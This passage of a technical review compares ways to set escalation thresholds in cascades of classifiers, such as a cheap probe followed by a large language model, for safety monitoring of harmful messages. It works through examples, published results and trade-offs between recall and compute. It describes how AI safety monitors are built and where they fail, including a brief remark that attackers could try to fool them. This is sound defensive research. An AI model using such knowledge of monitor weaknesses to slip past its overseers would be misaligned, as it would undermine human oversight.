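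Pona and colleagues used four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets and took the activations from Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model. Their strong expert, Gemma-3-27B, was clearly better than the probe. The weak expert was Llama-3.2-1B itself and did worse than the probe overall. Two examples with the strong expert show both ways uncertainty can fail.

| | MRI report on a wrist | Question about damaging someone's car |
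|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Low-stakes | High-stakes |
| Probe's score | 0.05 | Near 0 |
| Expert's score | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Uncertainty rank in a batch of 128 | 24 | 100 |
| Delegation value | −0.95 | +1.00 |

With a budget of 20%, the uncertainty rule escalated about 26 inputs from the batch. It escalated the MRI report, which the probe had classified correctly and the expert got wrong, but not the question about the car, where the probe was confidently wrong. The delegation-value probe made the right escalation decision for both. The uncertainty rule treated a score of 0.05 as uncertain because it measures distance from the median, and roughly half the batch scored lower.

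With a 35% budget and the strong expert, escalating by predicted benefit beat McKenzie and colleagues' rule by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy (the share of correct verdicts). With the weak expert, the gains were 4.4 and 6.6 points. The next table breaks down the calls to the strong expert at a 20% budget.

| Dataset | Escalated by predicted benefit | Average delegation value | Escalated by uncertainty | Average delegation value |
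|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats about harm | 31.8% | +0.47 | 11.4% | +0.49 |
| Clinical notes | 8.0% | +0.38 | 14.5% | +0.12 |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 31.5% | +0.25 | 11.3% | +0.33 |
| Tool use | 7.5% | +0.30 | 35.3% | +0.16 |

In two of the datasets, the expert helped slightly more per call on the inputs selected by uncertainty. But selecting by uncertainty sent few inputs from those datasets to the expert, and most of its calls went to tool use, where the expert helped less. With the datasets weighted by size, selecting by predicted benefit raised the probability of the correct label by about 7 points per input, compared with about 4 for uncertainty. These averages include inputs that weren't escalated and assume that the expert's score replaces the probe's.

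The uncertainty rule does not take the expert into account, so it escalated the same inputs to the weak expert. By the same calculation, those calls gained only about 0.2 points per input, because harm on the clinical notes cancelled most of the gains elsewhere. Escalating by predicted benefit still gained 3.5 points.

The delegation-value probe had an advantage besides its target, because it was trained on 1,380 examples from the four test datasets, while the safety probe was trained only on synthetic messages from GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from the intended setting noticeably improved a safety probe. An operator with 1,380 new labels could therefore retrain the safety probe instead, and the comparison doesn't show which use of the labels is better. Both the delegation-value study and *SafeRoute* also used fixed datasets, so they don't show how well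 a benefit predictor works when attackers try to fool it.

### Replacing the first score or averaging

Once the expert has run, the system can either replace the probe's score with the expert's or average the two. Averaging changes the probability of the correct label by *v*/2, so it halves both the gain from a good escalation and the damage from a bad one. Both methods use the same amount of compute.

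Averaging can't make up for sending the wrong inputs to the expensive stage. In the two examples above, the MRI report and the question about the car both average about 0.5, so no final threshold could reliably separate them. The delegation-value rule separates them by keeping the probe's score for the MRI report.

In the main comparison, predicted benefit used overwriting and uncertainty used averaging, as McKenzie and colleagues had done, so the gains could have come from the merging rule. Pona and colleagues repeated the experiment with every method using overwriting, then with every method using averaging. Predicted benefit kept its lead at low and moderate budgets both times. With the weak expert, overwriting hurt the uncertainty rule most, because averaging no longer limited the harm from its bad escalations.

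The merging rule also changes what the final threshold means. Suppose the system flags a message when its final score exceeds 0.5. Under overwriting, the expert's score must exceed 0.5. Under averaging, it must exceed 0.95 if the probe scored the message 0.05, but only 0.55 if the probe scored it 0.45. An operator who switches rules but keeps the same threshold will change both recall and the false positive rate, even if the system escalates the same messages.

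### Quotas and thresholds

McKenzie and colleagues' rule always escalates *k*% of a batch, whether or not the expert can help. This is harmful when the expert is weak. With overwriting and a quota of 100%, every method gives the same result as the expert alone, which here was worse than the probe alone. Even a perfect ranking by true delegation value can only delay the decline, because a large enough quota includes inputs whose delegation value is negative.

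A threshold can leave part of the budget unused. Pona and colleagues tried up to 100 thresholds on held-out data and discarded any that escalated more inputs without improving performance. Use of the weak expert levelled off near 35% of inputs, because looser thresholds mostly added inputs on which it was no better than the probe. With a budget of 80%, the quota rule called the weak expert on 80% of inputs and had lower AUROC and accuracy than the threshold rule had with 35%. Use of the strong expert levelled off later because calling it helped on more inputs.

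Performance with an uncertainty signal also levelled off when Pona and colleagues chose its threshold in the same way, but it stayed lower over most of the budget range. With the strong expert and a 35% budget, a fixed quota ranked by predicted benefit gained 3.8 AUROC points over McKenzie and colleagues' rule, and using a threshold instead gained 4.0. At that budget, the choice of signal therefore mattered far more than being able to stop early, which became important only when the budget exceeded the number of useful calls.

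A threshold on delegation value is also in different units from one on a harm score. The threshold in the two examples above was 0.39, so the system escalated an input only if the expert was predicted to raise the probability of the correct label by at least 39 percentage points. This gives equal weight to a point gained on a harmful message and a point gained on a harmless one, which is reasonable when half the examples are high-stakes. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, nearly all the training examples would be harmless, and the probe would mostly learn where the expert prevents false flags. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 100 wrongful refusals would need to multiply the delegation value of harmful examples by 100 before training the probe, and then choose the escalation threshold again.

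## How can the thresholds be searched for together?

The simplest method is to try every combination of thresholds. The operator runs each classifier once on every message in a calibration set and stores the scores, the correct labels and the compute each run used. A short program then replays the cascade for each combination and totals the misses, the false flags and the compute. The classifiers don't have to run again, because changing a threshold doesn't change the scores.

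Each later stage must score some messages that the deployed cascade would never send it, because a more lenient first threshold might have escalated them. He and colleagues limit this extra scoring by running their second stage only on documents that at least one of their candidate first thresholds would escalate.

Replaying the cascade for one combination of thresholds takes little time, but each added threshold multiplies the number of combinations. With 100 candidate values for each, two thresholds give 10,000 combinations, three give a million and eight give 10 quadrillion. In an AND cascade, the final threshold doesn't need to be searched, because lowering it never reduces recall or changes the compute. The best final threshold is always the lowest one that keeps the whole cascade within its false positive limit. A two-stage AND cascade therefore has only 100 combinations to compare.

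At the last stage of a safety cascade, the candidate thresholds also need finer spacing than percentiles of the scores provide. Percentiles are a natural choice because each step moves the same number of messages. But if 17% of traffic reaches the last stage, the top 1% of its scores already covers 0.17% of all traffic, which is more than a 0.1% limit on false positives allows.

### Skipping combinations that cannot win

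Chellapilla, Shilman and Simard (2006), in *Optimally Combining a Cascade of Classifiers*, searched for the thresholds of a chain of eight neural networks that read handwritten digits. The fastest network misread 26.5% of digits, while the slowest misread 1.1% and took 41.6 times as much compute. Each network classifies a digit if its confidence exceeds its threshold and otherwise passes the digit on, and the last network classifies whatever reaches it. With 32 candidate values per threshold, eight thresholds give about 1.1 trillion combinations, far too many to try them all.

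Their method, called branch and bound, sets the thresholds one at a time and keeps running totals of errors and cost. Suppose the limit on errors is 1.2%, or 60 of the 5,000 digits used for tuning. An answer is final once a network gives it, so later networks can't remove errors. If some value of the first threshold lets the first network misread 61 digits, no setting of the other seven can meet the limit, and the search skips all 34 billion combinations that begin with that value. It also abandons a partial combination as soon as its cost exceeds that of the best complete cascade found so far. To get a complete cascade early, the search starts each step by letting the current network answer everything that remains.

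These shortcuts discard only combinations that cannot be the best, so they give the same result as an exhaustive search. On the tuning digits, the best cascade was 10.4 times as fast as the slowest network with an error limit of 1.2%, and 20.8 times as fast with a limit of 2.2%. On new digits, the average speed-up was only 3.5 to 5 times, and error rates rose above the limits. Because the search compared so many combinations, the one it selected did well partly because it happened to suit the 5,000 tuning digits.

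Chellapilla and colleagues found that trying 32 to 64 values per threshold worked about as well as trying a separate value for every digit. Thresholds also carried over to new digits better when the search limited computing time instead of errors. With a limit on computing time, cascades two to four times as fast as the slowest network made almost no extra errors on new digits, and cascades four to eight times as fast made 10–15% more. This is probably because computing time depends on all 5,000 digits, while an error limit of 1.2% depends on about 60 mistakes.

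An operator could use the same search for an AND cascade with many stages, but with different rules for skipping combinations. The search can skip a partial combination whose misses or cost are already too high, because later stages can only add to them. Too many false flags aren't a reason to skip one, because a later stage may still clear them.

### Training the stages together

A threshold search does not change the classifiers. In two papers from 2010, researchers instead trained all the stages of a cascade together. Raykar, Krishnapuram and Yu did this for medical diagnosis, where later stages need more expensive tests, in *Designing Efficient Cascaded Classifiers*. Lefakis and Fleuret did it for finding faces and pedestrians in images, in *Joint Cascade Optimization Using a Product of Boosted Classifiers*.

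Hard thresholds make joint training difficult. Training usually improves a classifier through many small changes, but a small change seldom moves any example across a threshold, so the cascade's error rate usually stays the same and can't be used to tell which direction is better. Both papers therefore replace each threshold with a probability. Stage 1 passes an example on with probability *p*₁, stage 2 with probability *p*₂, and the cascade flags it with probability *p*₁*p*₂, which changes smoothly. Raykar and colleagues also include the expected cost of the tests, *c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ for two stages, so that training balances accuracy against cost.

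For a harmless example, the usual training penalty is −log(1 − *p*₁*p*₂). The slope of this penalty with respect to *p*₂, which is *p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁*p*₂), determines how strongly training pushes stage 2 to lower its score. With *p*₂ at 0.5, the slope is 1.64 if stage 1 gave the example a high score (*p*₁ = 0.9) and 0.01 if it gave a low one (*p*₁ = 0.01). Stage 2 therefore learns mostly from examples that would reach it. Likewise, training puts little pressure on stage 1 to lower its score for harmless examples that stage 2 clears easily. Training the stages in order can also give stage 2 the right examples, but stage 1 is then trained without information about which examples stage 2 will handle well.

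Joint training doesn't remove the need to search for thresholds, because a deployed cascade still needs hard ones. Joint training also requires access to every stage, and the last stage of a safety cascade is often a large prompted model that the operator can't retrain for this purpose. In that case, only the first stage can adapt. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that joint training might beat their cascade by making the probe uncertain on the right inputs. They searched for thresholds instead because that works with any existing probe.

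### Two thresholds in front of a fixed classifier

When the second stage only answers yes or no, only the first stage's two thresholds need to be chosen. Kramár and colleagues found a quick way to compute the whole cost-error frontier for this design. The core of the algorithm came from Gemini 3.0 Pro DeepThink and other AI models, and the researchers then checked and edited it.

The algorithm starts by escalating every input to the second stage, then removes inputs from that stage, starting from the two ends of the ranking. The probe can clear the inputs with the lowest scores and flag those with the highest. For each input, the algorithm calculates how much the loss would change if the probe decided instead of the second stage. The table shows these changes for eight invented inputs, with a loss of 3 for a miss and 1 for a false flag.

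| Input, by rising probe score | Correct label | Second stage's verdict | Change in loss if the probe clears it | Change in loss if the probe flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmless | clear | 0 | +1 |
| B | harmless | flag | −1 | 0 |
| C | harmless | clear | 0 | +1 |
| D | harmful | flag | +3 | 0 |
| E | harmless | clear | 0 | +1 |
| F | harmful | flag | +3 | 0 |
| G | harmful | clear | 0 | −3 |
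| H | harmless | clear | 0 | +1 |

If the second stage decides everything, the loss is 4, from a false flag on B and a miss on G. Adding up the table's columns from each end gives two curves. *L*(*k*) is the change in loss from clearing the *k* lowest inputs, and *R*(*k*) is the change from flagging the *k* highest.

| *k* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
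| *L*(*k*) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *R*(*k*) | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A program that moved a threshold one input at a time would not flag H, because that adds 1 to the loss. It would therefore never reach G, where flagging reduces the loss by 3. The algorithm avoids this by replacing each curve with its lower convex hull, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the points. On the hull of *R*, H and G form a single segment that reduces the loss by 1 per input. The hull of *L* begins with a segment for A and B, which reduces the loss by 0.5 per input.

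The slope never falls along a hull, so a better segment never comes after a worse one. The program can therefore merge the segments of both hulls into one list, sorted from lowest slope to highest, and work through it in order.

| Step | Change in loss per input | Inputs still escalated | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | – | 8 | 4 |
| Flag H and G | −1 | 6 | 2 |
| Clear A and B | −0.5 | 4 | 1 |
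| Clear C | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Flag F | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Flag E and D | +0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The best cascade escalates only D and E and has a loss of 1, compared with 2 for the probe alone and 4 for the second stage alone. An operator limited to one escalation has no good pair of thresholds, because escalating D by itself gives a loss of 2, the same as escalating nothing. Choosing at random between the last two rows of the table would average one escalation and a loss of 1.5.

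The merge works because the two ends don't affect each other unless they overlap. Clearing A, for example, doesn't change what happens when the probe flags H. Here the segments use up the eight inputs exactly, but with other data the last segment may include inputs that the probe has already dealt with from the other end. The operator should then directly test the threshold pairs on the part of the frontier nearest to zero escalation.

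Sorting *N* inputs by score takes on the order of *N* log *N* steps, and the hulls and the merge take about *N* more. Trying every pair of thresholds would mean testing 45 pairs for eight inputs and about 38 million for the 8,766 prompts in Kramár and colleagues' two main validation sets. A computer can test that many, but the merge makes it easy to recompute the frontier for many probes.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a simpler method, which escalates every input whose score is within a certain distance of the probe's usual decision threshold and varies only that distance. The band therefore extends equally far above and below the threshold, even when misses matter much more than false flags, or much less.

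The merge works only if the total loss is a sum over inputs. Weighted error rates meet this condition, but precision and F1 don't, because the effect of one error on them depends on all the others. If the second stage has its own threshold, or the system combines the two scores, the operator can fix the final threshold, compute the frontier, and repeat this for other values. If some inputs take more compute to escalate than others, the slopes should measure loss per unit of compute instead of per input.

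### Results with a probe and Gemini

Kramár and colleagues applied the algorithm to their selected probe and three versions of Gemini 2.5. Alone, the probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, compared with 3.71% for Flash-Lite, 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. When the probe ran first, Flash reached a lower error than it did alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Adding the probe also improved the results for Flash-Lite and Pro. Cascades with Flash beat those with Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison favoured Pro by treating its reasoning tokens as free.

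On each curve, the error falls as the probe escalates more prompts, reaches a minimum and then rises. The same happens in the eight-input example, where escalating A, B, G and H can only add second-stage errors on B and G.

The cost saving is far too large to be due to chance, but the accuracy gain might be. Most of the error bars overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into the methods' ranking. Picking the best of 100 training runs instead of the median one lowered test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the probe designs, more than the 0.6-point gap between the selected probe and Flash.

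The error bars for the cascades are rough. Kramár and colleagues calculated them by treating a cascade's error as an average of the probe's error and the language model's, weighted by how many prompts each decides. Such an average can never be lower than both, so the approximation leaves out the effect that lets a cascade have a lower error than either alone. They also drew the curves by varying the thresholds on the test data. They argue that this does little harm because only one quantity varies, but it still makes the lowest point on each curve look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

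Kramár and colleagues give two figures for the share of prompts sent to Flash at the lowest-error point: 8% in their main comparison and error-bar calculation, but about 3% where they explain why this point needs no randomization. They can't both be shares of the same set of prompts. If every prompt cost the same, a fiftieth of Flash's cost would mean sending it about 2% of prompts, which is closer to the lower figure. But some test prompts were close to a million tokens long, so 8% of prompts could also account for 2% of the cost if most of them were short. The higher figure may be a share of prompts and the lower one a share of cost, or they may come from different data. An operator planning from these results should allow for 8%, then measure the rate on real traffic, because more than a third of the test prompts were attacks.

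### Three places to stop

CascadeFilter, He and colleagues' document-finding system, has its two thresholds on different stages. The first decides whether the small model goes on from an excerpt to the full document, and the second whether the large model takes over. Raising either threshold therefore escalates more documents. Let *d*₁ be 1 if a document moves past the excerpt and 0 if it stops there, and let *d*₂ be 1 if the small model's confidence after the full document is also too low. The document's cost is

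*c*₁ + *d*₁*c*₂ + *d*₁*d*₂*c*₃

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the costs of the three readings, based on the document's length. Its error is

(1 − *d*₁)*a* + *d*₁(1 − *d*₂)*b*

where *a* is 1 if the answer from the excerpt differs from the large model's answer, and *b* is 1 if the answer from the full document does. There is no third term because He and colleagues define the large model's answer as correct. The search adds up the costs, averages the errors, and looks for the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost among those whose average error is within the limit.

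He and colleagues illustrate the costs with a document on which the small model's confidence is 0.85 after the excerpt and 0.90 after the full text. The three readings cost 1, 3 and 20.

| First threshold | Second threshold | Where the document stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.85 | excerpt | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | full document | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | large model | 24 |

Cost jumps when a threshold crosses a document's score and stays flat in between, so a search has no slope to follow. The set of acceptable pairs is also not convex. Suppose the small model has a confidence of 0.5 on both a document's excerpt and its full text, but is right only about the excerpt. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2 stop at the excerpt, with a correct answer. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6 send the document to the large model, which is correct by definition. Halfway between them, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 stop after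 the full text, with a wrong answer. A method that moves gradually from one good pair towards another could therefore get stuck.

The problem does have one convenient property. With the first threshold fixed, raising the second can only move documents from the small model to the large one, so error can only fall or stay the same. Raising the first threshold has no such guarantee, because the full text can mislead a small model that the excerpt did not. He and colleagues prove this with two documents:

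| | Confidence after excerpt | Answer from excerpt | Answer from full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 0.3 | right | wrong |
| Document 2 | 0.7 | wrong | right |

Both documents have a confidence of 0.8 after the full text, and the second threshold is 0.5, so neither reaches the large model. The cascade gets document 2 wrong with a first threshold of 0.2, both documents wrong at 0.5, and only document 1 wrong at 0.8. Raising the first threshold therefore takes the error from 50% to 100% and back to 50%.

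The search therefore tries up to 32 values of the first threshold and, for each one, looks for the lowest acceptable value of the second among up to 64 candidates. That value has the lowest cost for its first threshold, so the search only has to compare the resulting pairs and pick the one with the lowest cost. If the operator knew the large model's answer for every document, a binary search would find each second threshold in about seven checks. He and colleagues have the large model label only a sample, so they start with the strictest second threshold and try progressively looser ones, stopping at the first that fails a statistical test. This procedure lets them certify the chosen pair.

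An AND cascade is easier to search. Raising either threshold can only lower recall and the false positive rate, since a message must score above the thresholds of both stages to be flagged.

### What CascadeFilter achieved

He and colleagues tested the system in 13 settings from six datasets, including restaurant and film reviews, airline booking conversations and tweets. The small model was Qwen3-4B and the large one was GPT-5.5, which costs 25 to 150 times as much per token. The search needed the large model's answers for 119 to 3,618 documents per setting.

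On average, 58% of documents stopped at the excerpt, 28% stopped after the full text and 15% reached GPT-5.5. The share reaching GPT-5.5 ranged from 2.5%, when the question was whether a user profile contained a social media link, to 31%, when it was whether a film review focused on facts such as technical details. Accuracy against the datasets' own labels averaged 93.8%, compared with 71.6% for the small model alone. Removing the excerpt stage raised the cost by 88% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Removing the full-text stage raised the cost by 64% and lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

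The costs are less certain than these figures suggest. He and colleagues say nobody has audited them yet, and that the totals may count some stored predictions and reused labels twice. They also assigned the small model a nominal price of $0.20 per million tokens instead of measuring what it cost to run. They compared each rival system at a single setting, so the results don't show which system would cost least at the same accuracy.

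In one setting, the method's limit on total errors did little to prevent errors on the rarer answer, which is a further reason for caution when adapting it to safety. The task was to identify booking conversations that ended in a cancellation, a rare outcome. Accuracy was 90.7%, but macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, was only 59.4%.

### Moving every threshold together

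*Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (Shankar, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) uses a much smaller search. Its system varies the question as well as the model. For example, to find court opinions that overturn a lower court's decision, it might first ask a small model whether each opinion mentions a lower court. An AI agent proposes such questions, and the system chooses which to ask, in what order and with what thresholds. Even a simplified version of the ordering problem is NP-hard, so the system builds the cascade one question at a time, always adding the one that lowers the cost most.

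For each possible answer to each question, the system first finds the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers are accurate enough on a development set. Once the cascade is complete, the system raises all of the thresholds and then lowers them together in steps. Suppose one threshold started at 0.90 and the next higher confidence scores in the data were 0.93, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995. The system sets it to 0.995, then to 0.99, and so on down to 0.90. At each step, every other threshold also moves down one place in its own list of scores. The search stops when the cascade fails a test of its overall accuracy, and the system keeps the thresholds from the previous step.

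This step tests at most six settings, whereas CascadeFilter searches up to 2,048 pairs. The step can't make one stage stricter and another more lenient, which is how joint tuning saved nearly half the compute in the worked example. Shankar and colleagues say it exists to guarantee accuracy and does not reduce cost further. But a short list helps when labels are scarce, and their experiments used as few as 75 documents for each half of the development data. With so few, a search over thousands of combinations would probably pick one that did well by chance, as the search over digit classifiers did.

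Across eight tasks, with a target of 90% agreement with the large model, the system cost an average of 36% less than ordinary model cascades at production scale, but most of the savings came from sources other than the threshold search. In He and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 90.0% accuracy, 3.8 points below CascadeFilter. The two systems also select text and score confidence differently, so that gap doesn't measure the value of a better threshold search.

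### Predicting errors from a fitted curve

The methods so far count errors in labelled examples. Liskowski and Schmaus (2026), in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL*, estimate them from a curve instead. Their system, GAMCAL, is for databases that run a language model on each row of a table, and it has to set its thresholds while the rows are still arriving. The large model labels a sample of rows, and GAMCAL then fits a smooth, rising curve that converts the small model's score into a probability that the correct answer is yes. Each label therefore also helps to estimate the probability at nearby scores.

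The curve predicts the result of any pair of thresholds. Suppose three rows have probabilities of 0.02, 0.4 and 0.9. If the system answers no to the first, yes to the last and escalates the middle one, the expected errors are 0.02 misses and 0.1 false positives. The large model's answer counts as correct, so the middle row adds no error. The expected F1 is 0.956, compared with 0.776 if the small model answers for all three rows.

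GAMCAL then minimizes

*α* × error + (1 − *α*) × escalation rate

where error is 1 − F1, divided by its value when nothing is escalated. In the example, escalating the middle row brings this error from 1 down to 0.20 and raises the escalation rate from 0 to 0.33. With *α* at 0.5, the total drops from 0.50 to 0.27, so the escalation is worth it.

The thresholds can take any value between 0 and 1, but the total still changes in jumps, when a threshold crosses a row's score, so methods that follow a slope fail here too. GAMCAL uses differential evolution, which combines candidate pairs to make new ones and keeps those that do better. This takes very little time compared with the calls to the large model, but unlike the search by Chellapilla and colleagues or the merge by Kramár and colleagues, it doesn't guarantee the best pair.

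Liskowski and Schmaus compared GAMCAL with the existing LOTUS method, which estimates thresholds directly from samples. With escalation capped at 20% of rows, GAMCAL had the higher F1 on all six datasets. To reach an F1 of 0.95 on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, GAMCAL escalated 29% of rows and the LOTUS method escalated 70%. On scientific papers, however, GAMCAL had to escalate 62% of rows to reach the same F1 that the LOTUS method reached with 56%.

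Liskowski and Schmaus offer a second algorithm, SUPG-IT, for operators with fixed targets for precision and recall. The algorithm treats the large model as always right, so only the upper threshold can cause false positives and only the lower one can cause misses. Each target therefore determines one threshold. If the thresholds cross, the targets conflict, and the algorithm temporarily replaces both thresholds with a single one. SUPG-IT reached the highest F1 on three of the datasets, usually by escalating more. In a safety cascade, the second stage also makes errors, so each target would no longer determine one threshold on its own.

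The dataset most like safety traffic consisted of 250,000 pairs of newspaper headlines and excerpts, of which 0.9% matched. GAMCAL reached an F1 of 0.90 on it by escalating 9.4% of pairs to the large model, compared with 16.1% for LOTUS. But GAMCAL needs a minimum number of examples of each answer to fit its curve, and harmful messages may be much rarer than those matches. If 1 in 10,000 messages were harmful, finding twenty of them by random sampling would take about 200,000 calls to the large model.

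## When is stage-wise tuning badly suboptimal, and when is it harmless?

Stage-wise tuning needs much less data than a joint search, and each team can tune its own classifier. Whether a joint search is worth the extra work depends on the cascade. In the worked example, stage-wise tuning caught 44% of harmful messages and joint tuning caught 58%, but fairly small changes to the example can multiply that difference or almost remove it.

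### The face-detection recipe

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes the best-known stage-wise recipe. Its detector moves a small window across an image and runs a cascade at each position. Very few windows contain a face, so the early stages do very little computation. The first stage takes about 60 processor instructions and checks two features, one of which is whether the eye region is darker than the nose and cheeks below it. With a threshold low enough to keep every face in a validation set, this stage still discards half of the windows without a face.

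The designer picks a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate, and every stage has to meet both. Viola and Jones give the example of ten stages, each with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 30%:

*R* = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

*F* = 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

The whole detector therefore finds about 90% of faces and wrongly flags about 6 windows in a million. Training adds features to each stage until it meets its targets, then adds another stage if the cascade's false positive rate is still too high.

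Viola and Jones measure each stage only on the windows that earlier stages passed on, so multiplying the stages' rates gives the whole cascade's rate exactly, even when the stages' errors aren't independent. In the worked example, the operator instead measured the second stage on all traffic and ended up using only 36% of the permitted false positives. Viola and Jones's method avoids this waste because it keeps checking the false positive rate of the whole cascade.

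But the recipe doesn't trade one stage's misses against another's. It sets the same target for a stage that could easily keep 99.9% of faces as for one that can barely keep 99%. Viola and Jones knew this, and called the search for the best number of stages, stage sizes and thresholds "a tremendously difficult problem".

Luo greatly improved this detector by retuning all its thresholds jointly after training. Luo's patent describes one way to do this, which starts from the existing thresholds and changes one at a time by a small step. To reduce false positives, the search tightens the stage that loses the least recall per false positive removed. To increase recall, it loosens the stage that gains the most recall per false positive added. A further search then moves several thresholds at once to minimize either *F* − *hR* or log *F* − *h* log *R*, where *h* is the weight on recall. The logarithmic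 version compares relative changes, so if errors are independent, it leads to the condition from the worked example that every stage should have the same elasticity.

The closest numerical comparison comes from web search. In *Joint Optimization of Cascade Ranking Models*, Gallagher, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied cascades in which each stage scores a list of documents and passes on the highest-ranked ones. They trained all the stages together, so that errors in the final ranking also changed the early stages, and compared this with an existing cascade whose stages learn independently. The table gives NDCG@5, which measures the quality of the top five results (1 is perfect), and the average amount of computation needed for a document's features.

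| | Yahoo data, quality | Yahoo data, cost | Bing data, quality | Bing data, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, stages trained independently | 0.685 | 4,951 | 0.262 | 2,951 |
| Cascade, stages trained together | 0.728 | 4,751 | 0.465 | 1,728 |
| Single model trained to limit cost | 0.721 | 4,793 | 0.464 | 3,238 |
| Standard keyword formula | 0.667 | 150 | 0.257 | 100 |

On the Bing data, the jointly trained cascade had 77% higher quality and used 41% less computation than the independently trained one, but joint training shouldn't get all the credit. The independently trained cascade barely beat a keyword formula and did far worse than a single model, so it probably had other problems. It also used a different learning method, and three stages instead of four. Gallagher and colleagues fixed by hand how many documents each stage passes on, so their experiment compares ways of training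 classifiers, not ways of setting thresholds. The Yahoo result, a gain of 0.043 with slightly less computation, is a more plausible guide to the effect of joint training, though the learning methods differed there too.

### Where separate tuning loses a lot

The next table changes one condition of the worked example at a time. Unless a row gives other targets, the first stage still has a recall target of 95%, and the second has a false positive limit of 0.1% when used alone. The "last threshold reset" column shows results after lowering only the last threshold until the whole cascade reaches a false positive rate of 0.1% or the last stage passes everything. Joint tuning has no limit on compute.

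| Version of the example | Stage-wise recall | Last threshold reset | Joint tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.1% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Both stages limited to 0.1% false positives | 6.4% | 13.8% | 58.3% |
| Ten weak stages, each with 95% recall | 59.9% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
| Second stage only slightly better than the first | 17.7% | 26.9% | 35.7% |

**Separate false positive limits** do the most damage when errors are independent. Suppose two teams each run one stage, and each has promised to flag no more than 0.1% of harmless messages. The first stage needs a threshold of 3.09, which only 13.8% of harmful messages exceed, and the second stage catches fewer than half of those. The cascade wrongly flags one harmless message in a million, a thousandth of what the operator would accept. Resetting the last threshold can't fix this, because the first stage has already cleared 86% of the harmful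 messages.

With **many stages**, small losses in recall compound. The third row has ten independent stages, each as good as the original first stage. A recall of 95% looks safe for a single stage, but the recall of all ten together is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 59.9%. Together they flag about 0.004% of harmless messages, far below the limit. Joint tuning loosens every stage until it passes on half of the harmless messages it receives and 97.7% of the harmful ones.

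Viola and Jones's recipe would do better than the stage-wise figure here because it stops adding stages once the cascade meets its false positive target. With the same per-stage targets, it would stop after seven stages with a recall of 69.8%, and tuning those seven jointly would raise recall only to 71.4%. The large loss therefore comes from fixing the number of stages and their targets separately. A company that adds a filter after every incident and tests each one alone could end up in this position unintentionally.

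**When the second stage is only slightly better than the first**, the two should be about equally strict. In the last row, the mean score of harmful messages at the second stage is 2.2 instead of 3, so a random harmful message outscores a random harmless one 94% of the time, compared with 92% at the first stage. Joint tuning sets the thresholds at 1.67 and 2.03. Stage-wise tuning sets them at 0.36 and 3.09, leaving nearly all the rejecting to the second stage. Compared with joint tuning, this halves recall and escalates about eight times as many messages.

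**An expensive second stage** raises the total cost but doesn't affect recall. Stage-wise tuning escalates 36.1% of traffic from the first stage whatever the second stage costs, while joint tuning can achieve the same recall by escalating 2.1%. The table gives the total cost per message when the first stage costs 1.

| Cost of the second stage | Stage-wise cost | Lowest cost for the same recall | Ratio |
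|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.02 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 73 | 5.2 | 14 |

The ratio can't exceed about 17 (36.1% divided by 2.1%), because at that point the second stage uses almost all the compute. If the second stage needs little compute, tuning jointly would save the operator very little compute, although recall could still improve.

### Where it loses almost nothing

Stage-wise tuning loses little when the second stage is nearly perfect. If the mean score of harmful messages at that stage is 6 instead of 3, stage-wise tuning catches 94.8% of them. Resetting the last threshold raises this to 94.9%, and matching the stage-wise recall with as little compute as possible saves only about 1%. The second stage already catches almost every harmful message it receives, so using the rest of the permitted false positives would add almost no recall.

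The first-stage target still matters in that case. An operator who escalated nearly all traffic would catch 99.8% of harmful messages, but would use about 21 units of compute per message instead of 8.2. The operator can make this trade-off between compute and recall by looking at the first stage alone.

The first stage's threshold is easy to choose when that stage misses almost nothing. Suppose it identifies 90% of harmless traffic as ordinary, wrongly clears only 0.1% of harmful messages, and can't separate harmful from harmless in the rest. Its threshold then has only one sensible setting, because raising it would clear the remaining harmful messages at the same rate as the remaining harmless ones, and lowering it would waste compute.

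The second threshold can still be badly wrong if the second stage is tuned alone. If that stage's false positives are spread evenly over harmless traffic, the first stage removes 90% of them. The cascade's recall is then 46%, and resetting the second threshold raises it to 75%. But if all of those false positives fall in the 10% of traffic that the first stage escalates, resetting the threshold gains nothing. The second case seems closer to what happens with a topic filter such as OpenAI's, since a classifier for dangerous biology rarely flags unrelated text such as a recipe.

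**Thresholds whose effects add up** can be set separately without making the result worse. This is true of the two thresholds on a probe in Google DeepMind's design, as long as the ranges they clear and flag don't overlap. In the earlier example with eight inputs, the best lower threshold reduced the loss by 1, the best upper threshold reduced it by 2, and using both reduced it by 3. But the operator must apply the same penalty for each escalation to both thresholds. Giving each threshold its own escalation quota would make separate tuning suboptimal again.

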